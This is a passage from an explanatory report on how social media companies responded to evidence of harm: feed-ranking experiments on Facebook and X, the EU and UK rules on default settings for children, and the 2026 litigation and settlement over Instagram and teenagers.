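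The usual feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut such content by 24% for the entire experiment, then without them the usual feed would have contained 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78%, as much as the chronological feed, which is still 22% less. The measures were absent for the first 40 of the 90 days, which would make their effect on the average smaller. This estimate is rough because the two research teams defined untrustworthy content differently, but it suggests that the criticism weakens the finding about misinformation without overturning it.

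A more basic limitation of the finding about attitudes is that changing the feed for a few thousand people leaves everyone else's incentives as they were. A user with a chronological feed would still see posts that the Polish party wrote for the engagement formula. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about Guess and colleagues' experiment. In the paper's own survey about individual posts, Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents after seeing posts chosen by the engagement ranking than after seeing posts from a chronological feed.

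Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project appointed to evaluate it, called the studies rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

### Experiments on X

Researchers have since found ways to test feeds without a company's permission. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in summer 2023 on X, formerly Twitter, which then let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

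Among participants who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts by about 20% and of liberal posts by about 3%, and it cut posts from news organisations by 58%.

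A rightward shift in people's opinions is not a harm in itself, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. For the question of correction, it matters more that switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. Users who tried the algorithm had begun to follow conservative activists, and people generally keep following such accounts, and seeing their posts, after they return to a chronological feed. This could also help explain the null results on Facebook, where participants had used the algorithm for years before researchers removed it.

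Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed over the default respond differently to the algorithm. Only 24% of participants had made that choice. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

Other experiments have reordered the algorithmic feed instead of replacing it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people, moving those posts down the feed reduced affective polarization by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards each party.

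*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, for example, and another added reliable news. On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an average of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction would offset two and a half years of growth. The researchers found no improvement in well-being, news knowledge or views on political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

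With the tested rankings, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X, at least, might be able to make its feed less divisive without losing its audience. The experiment covered only desktop computers, so a company would need to test the same rankings in its mobile apps, where people may behave differently.

### Meta's reversal in 2025

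After the Capitol attack, Facebook responded mainly by showing people less politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a decline in the visibility of news to the company's ranking changes. This is a blunt way to reduce misinformation because it makes accurate news less visible too.

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would recommend more political content again, relax some of its rules on speech, and end its American fact-checking programme, in which independent organisations rated posts and Meta showed false ones to fewer people. Volunteers would write corrective notes instead, as they did on X. Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta had wrongly removed too many posts. He accepted that the company would miss more harmful material under the new approach.

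The change took effect in April. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses a newer study whose researchers concede that the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" in the United States and that exposure to falsehoods could rise. The study's main finding is that such exposure is rare, but 12 of its 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and it relied entirely on Meta's measuring tools.

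Meta announced the reversal two months after Trump, who had previously threatened Zuckerberg with prison, won the presidential election. When a reporter asked whether those threats had led to the change, Trump said they probably had. That doesn't prove they did, and Zuckerberg may sincerely have disliked the old policy. Still, *The Problem of Platform Self-control* had already argued that fear of retaliation by politicians leads platforms to act against their own long-term interests. It cites a whistleblower's claim that Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of policy, had discouraged action against the far-right publisher Breitbart by asking colleagues whether they wanted a fight with its former chairman, Steve Bannon. Kaplan was in charge of Meta's global affairs when the company announced the reversal in January 2025.

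### The European right to another feed

Since August 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed of the accounts a person follows satisfies this rule.

Meta offered such feeds, but its apps returned to the profiled feed when a user closed and reopened them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and on October 2, 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled that this design broke the law. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice easy to find and preserve it between visits for Dutch users, or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

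The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, has moved more slowly on feeds. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue ticks, X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission widened an existing investigation of X to include the risks of its recommender system.

The law gives Europeans the right to another feed, but even perfect enforcement would not make that feed the default. About three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using X's default feed, although they could switch with one tap. The 2020 experiment also suggests that people who switch may see less incivility but more misinformation. There is little evidence so far that having the choice reduces harm.

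### The five-part record

Facebook's record on the angry reaction differs from its record on the election measures. X has no entry because the experiments there tested either changes made by researchers or existing settings, and none measured a fall in harm after X changed its own feed.

| | Angry reaction | Election measures |
|---|---|---|
| First public evidence | Autumn 2021, from leaked documents; staff had confirmed the harm internally in 2019 | The 2016 election and its aftermath |
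| First fix | Small cut in 2018; weight reduced to zero in September 2020 | 63 temporary changes from about November 2020 |
| Measured change | Less misinformation and graphic violence, by an unpublished amount | Untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% |
| Pressure | Mainly the company's own engineers, after managers had rejected earlier proposals | Fear of unrest and of public blame; no law required the changes |
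| Whether it lasted | Still in place in October 2021, when Facebook last confirmed it | No; exposure had risen again by March 2021 |

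## Children's default settings under the UK design code

The European right to a feed without profiling helps only people who choose that feed. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which took full effect in September 2021, instead requires online services to start anyone under 18 on the more protective setting. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap then changed many of their defaults, and regulation was probably the main reason. How far these changes reduced harm is much less clear.

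### What the code requires

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote the code because a 2018 law required it to. The code's 15 standards apply to any service that children are likely to use, including services meant mainly for adults. For example, companies must keep location tracking off by default, and they must not nudge children into weakening their privacy. Profiling must also be off unless the company has a compelling reason to turn it on and protects children from its harmful effects.

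The standard on defaults requires settings to be "high privacy" unless the company can justify a different setting in the child's best interests. ICO's *Default settings* explains that other users can then see a child's personal data only if the child changes a setting to allow it. The company can use the data only to run the basic service until the child switches on anything more. Settings for new features added in an update must also start at high privacy. The ICO reasons that many children never change the settings a company gives them.

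Rules about content require a company to decide whether each post is illegal or harmful. A default setting avoids many of these decisions. If a 14-year-old's account is private, strangers can't see her photos, and no moderator has to judge what the photos show. But the code is part of data protection law, so it deals with content only where a company uses a child's data to choose what the child sees. A separate law, the Online Safety Act 2023, requires companies to protect children from harmful posts and videos, such as those depicting self-harm.

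### What the companies changed

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) found 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced between 2017 and early 2024. Of these, 63 were default settings or other built-in protections, and 37 were user tools, such as parental controls and comment filters. The rest gave families information or improved support, such as ways to report abuse.

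The changes peaked at 42 in 2021, the year the code took effect. The four companies had introduced 12 default protections in the previous four years, or three a year. They introduced 25 in 2021, 21 of them in the summer or early autumn, and then about 12 a year until the study ended. In July 2021, for example, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16, or under 18 in some countries.

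Wood also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why. Only eight replied, and they gave limited information, so he had to rely mostly on what companies chose to publish. His team heard of some major changes that companies had never announced.

Wood has an interest in the answer because he was deputy information commissioner from 2016 to 2022 and oversaw the code's development. Baroness Kidron, who introduced the measure in Parliament, founded the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group that funds the research centre that published his study. Readers can check Wood's count because he links to the announcement of every change, but his view that regulation caused the changes needs more scrutiny.

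### Did the code cause the changes?

The timing is consistent with the code having prompted the changes, but a deadline gives companies a reason to publicise changes as well as to make them. Some of the 2021 peak may therefore reflect more announcements rather than more changes. The announcements also give little evidence of companies' motives, since only five mentioned any law and none mentioned the code.

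The companies were more forthcoming with legislators. In September 2020 a TikTok executive told a House of Commons committee that the code was "already changing our business operations". A year later Google told Parliament that it had added protections for children and teenagers to comply with the code. Companies have reasons to flatter the people who regulate them, but these statements are still better evidence of the code's influence than a press release that doesn't mention it.

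The most convincing case is a much smaller one, that of Poki, a free gaming site with more than 60 million users. Poki was tracking children by default and sharing their data with other companies. The 5Rights Foundation approached it with evidence that this did not meet the code. After eight months of discussions, Poki switched to high-privacy defaults and ended precise location tracking, but only in the United Kingdom. It would have had little reason to limit the changes to one country if it had been acting on its own initiative or responding to general public concern.

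The four large companies made many of their changes in several countries, so they offer a less clean comparison. TikTok told the US Senate in 2021 that it had voluntarily adopted much of the code in America. That may have helped American children, but it left researchers without an unaffected group to compare with British children.

The companies also faced pressure from elsewhere, as the European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, the UK Parliament was examining the bill that became the Online Safety Act, and American senators were questioning the companies about children's safety. Nearly all of this was regulation or the threat of it, so the case that regulation in general prompted the changes is stronger than the case that the code alone did. All four companies belong to NetChoice, a trade body that sued to block California's version of the code, which suggests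 they would not have adopted everything in it unprompted.

Companies responded without facing much punishment. The ICO wrote to 55 companies and carried out 11 audits, but by May 2024 it had taken no formal action under the code.

### From default settings to user tools

Wood's follow-up study covers 2024 to 2026 and a much wider group of 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), a summary of the study, reports 108 changes. Only five platforms answered Wood's questions, and several large ones said they lacked the resources to respond.

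The second study's total of 108 can't be compared with the earlier 128 because it covers many more platforms, but the four large companies can be compared with their own past. Their most common kind of change shifted from default settings to user tools, mainly parental controls, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). On the other platforms, built-in protections remained the most common change. Wood could not tell what had prompted the changes at AI companies.

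An innocent explanation for the shift is that a company can make teenagers' accounts private only once, and then has fewer defaults left to fix. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that smaller platforms may now be following a path the big four took years ago. Wood counted new measures rather than all those in force, so the shift doesn't mean the companies withdrew their 2021 defaults. A count also gives a minor tool as much weight as a major default, such as the private accounts in Instagram's Teen Accounts.

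By 2024 all four companies offered a feed that did not rely on profiling, but it was not the default, so a child had to find the option and choose it. The 5Rights Foundation argues in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* that the large companies have not changed defaults that are risky but profitable.

Default settings matter because very few families use parental controls. Snap told the US Senate that 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18 had them, or 0.67%. Anonymous sources inside Meta told The Washington Post that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, and that only a single-digit percentage of those teenagers' parents had adjusted any settings. If both figures are right, parents had changed the settings of fewer than 1% of Instagram's teenagers. The sources' account is consistent with Snap's figure. TikTok declined to give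 the Senate its number, citing commercial confidentiality.

Suppose a setting halves unwanted messages from strangers for every child who has it. If it were a parental control used at the same rate as Snap's, it would reduce the total number of these messages by about a third of 1%, compared with 40% if it were on by default and 80% of children kept it. The 80% is hypothetical, and the children of parents who use controls may face more or less risk than average, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

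Tools can also fail to help people who use them. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, surveyed social media users aged 16 and over and found that 26% had tried controls over the content they saw. Of those, 38% said their experience had improved, which is about one in ten of all the users surveyed. A review of research on parental controls found a mixture of benefits, harms and no effect, though parents valued them as part of a wider conversation with their children.

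### Age checks

Default settings for children work only if the company knows which users are children. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 gets an adult's settings. The ICO estimated that TikTok had up to 1.4 million British users under 13 in 2020.

Companies have since added many more age checks. Posos Devrani reports that 46 of the 70 platforms in Wood's second study used at least one method, most often software that estimates age from a picture of the user's face. But LSE notes that 11 platforms still relied entirely on users to state their age.

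Survey results differ widely on how often children get past the checks. In research by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, almost half of children thought age checks were easy to bypass and around a third said they had done it. More than a quarter of parents said they had let their child do so. In Ofcom's figures, reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*, only 5% of children said they had bypassed a check and 16% believed they could. The surveys may have counted different things as a bypass, and children may not admit to it, so the true rate is uncertain.

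The software may miss children even if few of them deliberately cheat. In July 2026 Ofcom expressed "serious doubts" about age inference, which some social media companies were using as their main way of identifying children. It said some companies might be failing to detect significant numbers of children, and it was investigating TikTok.

The design code allows companies to avoid the problem by applying its standards to everyone, as Poki did for all its British users. The large platforms have less reason to do this, because they earn money from targeted advertising to adults. Strict checks that turned children away would also cost them advertising revenue. One study that Wood cites estimated that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American users under 18 in 2022.

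### The safe harbour

The Online Safety Act's duties to children came into force in July 2025. Nine months later, Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content. Internet Matters' *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026) found no significant change in the harm children experienced online. Nine months is a short time, and neither report tested the effect of the private accounts that companies introduced in 2021. But the results have added to an argument about the Act's safe harbour clause.

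Under section 49 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company counts as complying with a duty if it takes the measures Ofcom's codes of practice recommend for that duty. These codes are separate from the ICO's design code. A company that follows Ofcom's codes is safe from penalty even if children are still harmed on its service.

Eleven organisations argue against this in 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025). Ofcom's draft code for children contained 40 measures but did not cover every risk in Ofcom's own register. For instance, the register included livestreams that expose children to suicide and self-harm, but the draft had no measure for livestreaming. A company could identify such a risk in its own assessment, do nothing about it and still comply. Critics also feared that companies already doing more than the code required would cut back. In Posos Devrani's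 words, "codes become ceilings rather than floors". She and Wood want Parliament to repeal the safe harbour.

The first argument for keeping the safe harbour is fairness. Without it, a company could follow every recommendation and still be fined because the regulator later decided it should have done something else. Large companies can pay lawyers to manage that uncertainty, but a small forum might shut down or delete lawful posts to be safe. The Act requires Ofcom's measures to be clear and detailed so that companies know what to do. It also lets companies meet their duties in other ways, which leaves room for better ideas.

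Ofcom can also tighten the codes. In November 2026 the government presented amendments to four of them and one new code to Parliament. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, said the changes would include removing illegal content from children's recommended feeds. The process is slow, because Ofcom must consult widely, gather evidence and then wait at least 40 days while Parliament considers a draft. Companies can release several new versions of a product in that time. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, regards these requirements as necessary safeguards when a regulator is given wide powers.

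Posos Devrani also links the safe harbour to the large companies' shift towards parental controls, but this part of the argument is weak because smaller platforms have the same safe harbour and kept adding built-in protections. The concern about known risks is more persuasive. Parliament could address it by withdrawing the safe harbour where a company's own assessment has found a serious risk that the codes don't cover. But that would give companies a reason to avoid finding risks, much as YouTube's lawyers reportedly advised staff not to look for troubling videos, so the change would also require independent testing.

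### The five-part record

1. **First public evidence:** There is no single date, but by 2017 the British government had a review of research on the risks children faced online.
2. **First fix:** The four large companies announced a few default protections between 2017 and 2020, and most of the first large group in the months around September 2021.
3. **Measured change:** The effect on harm is largely unmeasured. Wood counted changes to products, and Ofcom's finding of no significant change concerns harmful content under a later law. The defaults may well have protected many children, but nobody has shown by how much.
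4. **Pressure:** Regulation, mainly the approach of a legal deadline rather than fines. The British code probably mattered most in 2021, and European law added to it later.
5. **Whether it lasted:** The code is still in force, and since February 2026 data protection law itself has required services to take account of children's need for greater protection, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. There is no sign that the large companies have withdrawn the 2021 defaults, but there is little independent auditing of whether they work. A ban on social media for under-16s, which Coogan Jobes (2026), in *Government confirms further online safety measures for young people*, expects to take effect in spring 2027, would leave many of these settings protecting only 16- and 17-year-olds and younger children who get past the age checks.

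## Instagram and teenagers

Instagram began making younger teenagers' accounts private in July 2021, shortly before Britain's design code took full effect. Private accounts keep strangers away, but many critics worried more about how the app made teenagers feel about themselves. In 2017 the Royal Society for Public Health, a British charity, asked 1,479 people aged 14 to 24 to rate five social networks, and they rated Instagram the worst for their mental health. In 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Instagram's owner, Meta, to limit how long teenagers can use the app.

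### What the company's researchers found

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal research from documents Frances Haugen had taken from Facebook (now Meta). One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A March 2020 presentation reported that, among teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. The 2019 slide left out that condition, so it made the problem look more widespread than the research had shown.

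Facebook replied that the other two-thirds of these girls said Instagram made no difference or made them feel better. It added that body image was the worst result among 12 issues, that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers, and that none of it could establish cause.

The last point is correct, since teenagers can be wrong about what makes them unhappy. But a social network company can run experiments, and Meta did. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. A spokesman later said the method was flawed because people who believed Facebook was bad for them would naturally feel better after quitting. This is a fair criticism of almost every experiment of this kind, but it was a reason to design a better one rather than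 to stop.

In 2021, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, told Zuckerberg about a survey in which roughly one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta's public reports looked far more reassuring because they gave the share of views that went to posts that broke its rules.

Bullying can make up a tiny share of the posts people view and still reach a large share of users. Suppose 0.05% of the posts viewed on an app involve bullying, and a teenager sees 600 posts a week. The chance of seeing at least one of them is 1 − 0.9995⁶⁰⁰, or about 26%. A company that tracks only the share of views could therefore believe it had nearly eliminated a problem that about a quarter of its users encounter in any given week.

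### Hidden likes

Instagram had already tried to reduce the pressure on users to compare themselves with others. In 2019 it began hiding the number of likes on other people's posts, first in Canada, then in six more countries and for some users elsewhere. Teenagers had told the company that like counts made them anxious.

According to the leaked documents, the trial did not change overall measures of well-being, but staff expected the press and parents to see hidden likes as a sign that the company cared. In May 2021 Instagram gave everyone the option to hide like counts. It said some people had found hiding them beneficial, while others had found it annoying because they used the counts to see what was popular.

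Letting users choose whether to hide likes was a reasonable response to a disappointing trial, although a measure of overall well-being could easily miss an improvement among the minority of teenagers who suffer most from comparing themselves with others. Instagram could instead have hidden like counts by default only for teenagers.

### Teen Accounts and the 2025 test

Instagram launched Teen Accounts in September 2024. They made the accounts of users under 18 private, restricted who could message them, filtered some sensitive content, muted notifications overnight and reminded users to leave after an hour. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. By April 2025 Meta counted 54 million active Teen Accounts and said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default protections.

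That figure shows that the defaults stayed on. Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at two American universities, joined several campaign groups, including some founded by bereaved parents, to test whether Instagram's safety tools worked. They published the results in September 2025 as *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. The testers set up teen and adult test accounts, then tried what a curious teenager, a bully or a predatory adult might do.

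Researchers could test 47 of the safety features Meta had announced. They judged that eight worked as described, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 (64%) no longer existed or were ineffective. For example, a filter failed to stop an abusive message urging its recipient to commit suicide, and the search box suggested terms related to eating disorders. Adults could also message teenagers who did not follow them, though Meta fixed this after the testing period.

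Meta said that the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them. It also said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Meta did not publish the data behind these statements, so outsiders could not check the size of the improvements.

Both sides could be right. A filter that a determined tester can defeat may still stop many ordinary insults, and a test with a few accounts can't show how often a tool fails for millions of users. Béjar and the campaign groups were also committed critics of Meta. But anyone could repeat their tests, and finding that a feature no longer exists doesn't require a large sample.

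### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

Researchers disagree about how much harm there was to correct. Most experiments ask people to give up or limit social media and compare them with others who use it as usual. The largest was by Allcott and colleagues, who in 2020 paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the American election. Compared with people who deactivated for only one week, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations among about 20,000 Facebook users and by 0.04 among about 15,600 Instagram users. The Instagram benefit was concentrated among women under 25, but all participants were adults.

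A smaller experiment tested the complaint about body image more directly. Thai and colleagues (2023) recruited 220 students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression, and asked half to limit social media to an hour a day. After three weeks, that group felt better about their appearance and weight than the others.

Ferguson, a psychologist sceptical of these harms, combined 27 experiments on social media use and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero (Ferguson, 2024). Haidt and Rausch, who believe social media has greatly harmed young people, replied that he had mixed very short experiments with longer ones. People who quit social media for a day or two may feel worse because they miss it, and in the experiments that lasted several weeks, Haidt and Rausch found that quitting had benefits.

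Such experiments, like the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook, are limited because everyone else carries on as before. A teenager who quits Instagram alone may lose touch with friends who stay on it. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) avoided this problem by studying the mid-2000s, when Facebook opened to American colleges one after another. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college, compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. But the study covered college students, and Facebook had no like button at the time.

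Cohort studies, which follow the same children for years, have produced conflicting results. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. Children who used more social media than they usually did tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict heavier use. Researchers at the University of Manchester, who followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year.

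Researchers disagree partly because they average different things. Orben and Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) objected that this figure combined boys with girls and television with social media. When they looked only at girls' social media use, they found a considerably stronger link, though a correlation can't show whether the apps make girls unhappy or girls who are already unhappy use them more.

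People also disagree about whether a small effect matters. Suppose depressive symptoms follow a bell curve and the worst-affected 10% of teenagers need treatment. If social media worsened everyone's symptoms by 0.04 standard deviations, the share needing treatment would rise to about 10.7%. No individual teenager would notice a change this small, but there would be about 7,000 more cases per million teenagers.

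In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it accepted that social media might harm some young people. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that Instagram has made some teenagers feel worse, especially girls already unhappy with their bodies, but does not establish that Instagram caused much of the general rise in teenage depression.

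### The verdicts of March 2026

After the 2021 newspaper reports, nearly every U.S. state attorney general joined an investigation of Instagram, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. In October 2023, a group of states sued Meta in federal court in California, alleging that it had designed its apps to keep young people hooked, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Other states, families, and school districts filed their own suits.

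On March 24, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that reviewed the court papers. The state had asked for $2 billion (Reason, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child.

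The K.G.M. jury decided that the companies had harmed one person, which is compatible with a small average effect. The damages were trivial for both companies, but thousands of similar claims were pending. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by mid-July both companies had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

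Meta avoided a verdict in the first school-district case. On May 21 it settled with Breathitt County, Kentucky, whose lawsuit the court had chosen as a test case from more than 1,200, according to pq-cybarg's *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*, a private individual's compilation of the litigation.

The New Mexico trial then moved to a second phase, in which Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided what Meta had to do. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared the psychological harm to children from Meta's platforms to pollution from factories. On August 6 he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, display warnings and restrict its AI chatbots. He set no deadline for these changes, and Meta said it would appeal.

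The two New Mexico penalties totaled $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). According to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, a separate $25 billion New Mexico judgment concerns Meta's statements about data privacy, not Instagram's effect on teenagers.

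### The August settlement

The states' federal trial began in Oakland on August 18. Béjar testified first, and Zuckerberg was due to appear. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely or impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). On August 26 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement as a court judgment the same day.

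PPC Land's account of the agreement shows that many of its terms are default settings that a teenager can't switch off without a parent's approval:

- **Daily limit:** Two hours in total across Instagram and Facebook. Messaging doesn't count, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes.
- **Night block:** No access to feeds or videos from midnight to 6am, though messaging still works.
- **Notifications:** Muted from 10pm to 7am and during school hours, with exceptions such as security alerts.
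- **Likes:** Hidden on teenagers' own posts and on everyone else's.

Under the agreement, Meta must also block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and a parent can't lift that ban. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow instead of recommended posts, and to turn off autoplay, but Meta doesn't have to apply either protection unless the teenager or a parent asks for it.

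Like the British defaults, these protections depend on age checks. Within a year, Meta must use methods that mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds, for adults. The limits are looser at first for methods that Meta builds itself. If Meta hasn't assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat the user as a teenager, whatever birthday they gave.

An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years. Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and night block last only five unless Meta's rivals accept similar rules.

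### Seventeen billion or eighteen?

The states announced a settlement of up to $17.1 billion, while Meta (2026) put it at about $18 billion. The difference is mainly Texas's separate agreement, worth more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds the two to get roughly $18 billion.

The court papers give a third figure, $17.21 billion. This includes $11.66 billion in guaranteed payments and $5.02 billion in conditional ones over ten years. Meta will also pay $459 million to settle unrelated complaints about its sharing of Facebook users' data, and $75 million towards the states' costs. Without the $75 million, the total is $17.14 billion, so the states probably excluded their costs from the figure they announced.

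Meta is certain to owe these states about $12.2 billion, including the costs and the money for the unrelated complaints. Each guaranteed yearly instalment of $1.17 billion equals about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit.

### The clause about rivals

The conditional $5 billion depends on other companies. The agreement names Snap, TikTok and YouTube as Meta's main competitors. If all three become subject to similar limits and age checks, along with any new competitor that grows large enough, Meta's own limits tighten:

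| | Current terms | If rivals adopt similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Duration of both | Five years | Ten years |
| Maximum payment | $12.2 billion | $17.2 billion, if the most profitable rivals also pay |

The tighter daily limit would halve the time allowed to a teenager who uses only Instagram, but it would not affect one who already splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook.

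Meta must pay the extra $5 billion only if each rival with annual profits above $10 billion also owes the states at least that much. Meta's public summary mentions only YouTube and TikTok, but under the agreement Snap must accept the limits too.

Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is a good argument for common rules, since two hours of Instagram followed by three of TikTok may be no improvement. It also suits Meta, because common rules would remove the disadvantage of being the only major platform with these limits, as Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that when the states sued Meta in 2023, the company complained that they should have worked with the whole industry on common standards.

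In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) calls the $5 billion a bounty that a corporation pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. A month after Meta settled, TikTok made a similar arrangement with Alabama, agreeing to pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. An attorney general with that much money at stake may care more about signing a deal than about whether its terms protect children.

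Other clauses link the companies' terms more directly. If a state gives a rival easier terms on age checks, time limits or auditing, it must offer Meta comparable relief. For two years, any stricter time limits that Meta accepts in another state also apply in all the states in the settlement. These clauses could create a common minimum standard or gradually loosen the rules, depending on what Meta's rivals can negotiate.

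### Objections to the terms

Béjar called the settlement a significant milestone but told Fortune (2026) that it "allows Meta to define harm". He thinks a daily limit leaves the content unchanged, and compares it to limiting a child to two hours of cigarettes a day, which would still be bad for the child. He wants independent surveys of what teenagers experience, and he wants Meta to be required to improve the results. The Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, also wants outsiders to inspect the systems that identify children, rather than just check that Meta has switched the features on.

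The experiments on reducing use support the daily limit somewhat more than Béjar's analogy suggests. The students in Thai and colleagues' study felt better about their bodies after cutting back, even though the experiment didn't change the content they were shown. But they were limited to one hour a day across all social media, not just Instagram.

Béjar also expects the states to keep the audit reports confidential, according to Tech Policy Press, so parents won't see the data. The auditor must publish a summary of each report, including any recommendations and whether Meta adopted them. These summaries will give outsiders more information than they had before, but not enough to measure harm themselves.

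EPIC, a digital rights group, welcomed the terms but noted that many overlap with state laws or with features Meta already claimed to offer. A court order that repeats an existing promise still has some value, because Meta can't quietly withdraw the feature. Given the results of the 2025 test, this may be one of the settlement's more useful effects.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that his state had won stronger protections in court, including a ban on romantic AI chatbot conversations with minors. However, New Mexico's order has a looser time limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

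Others think the settlement goes too far. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports a concern that the states obtained concessions that would violate the First Amendment if a law or court imposed them. A company can agree to restrictions that a government couldn't force on it, so this isn't a decisive objection to Meta's own settlement. The objection is more serious for the clause about rivals, which gives states a financial reason to press the same restrictions on companies that haven't agreed to them.

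### Compliance so far

Few of the deadlines have passed. Meta had to make its first payment by September 26, 2026, and choose an auditor by October 26. The chronological feed option and the pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use are due in late December, most other product changes in late February 2027, and the age checks in August 2027. Meta had begun introducing some of the changes before it settled, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

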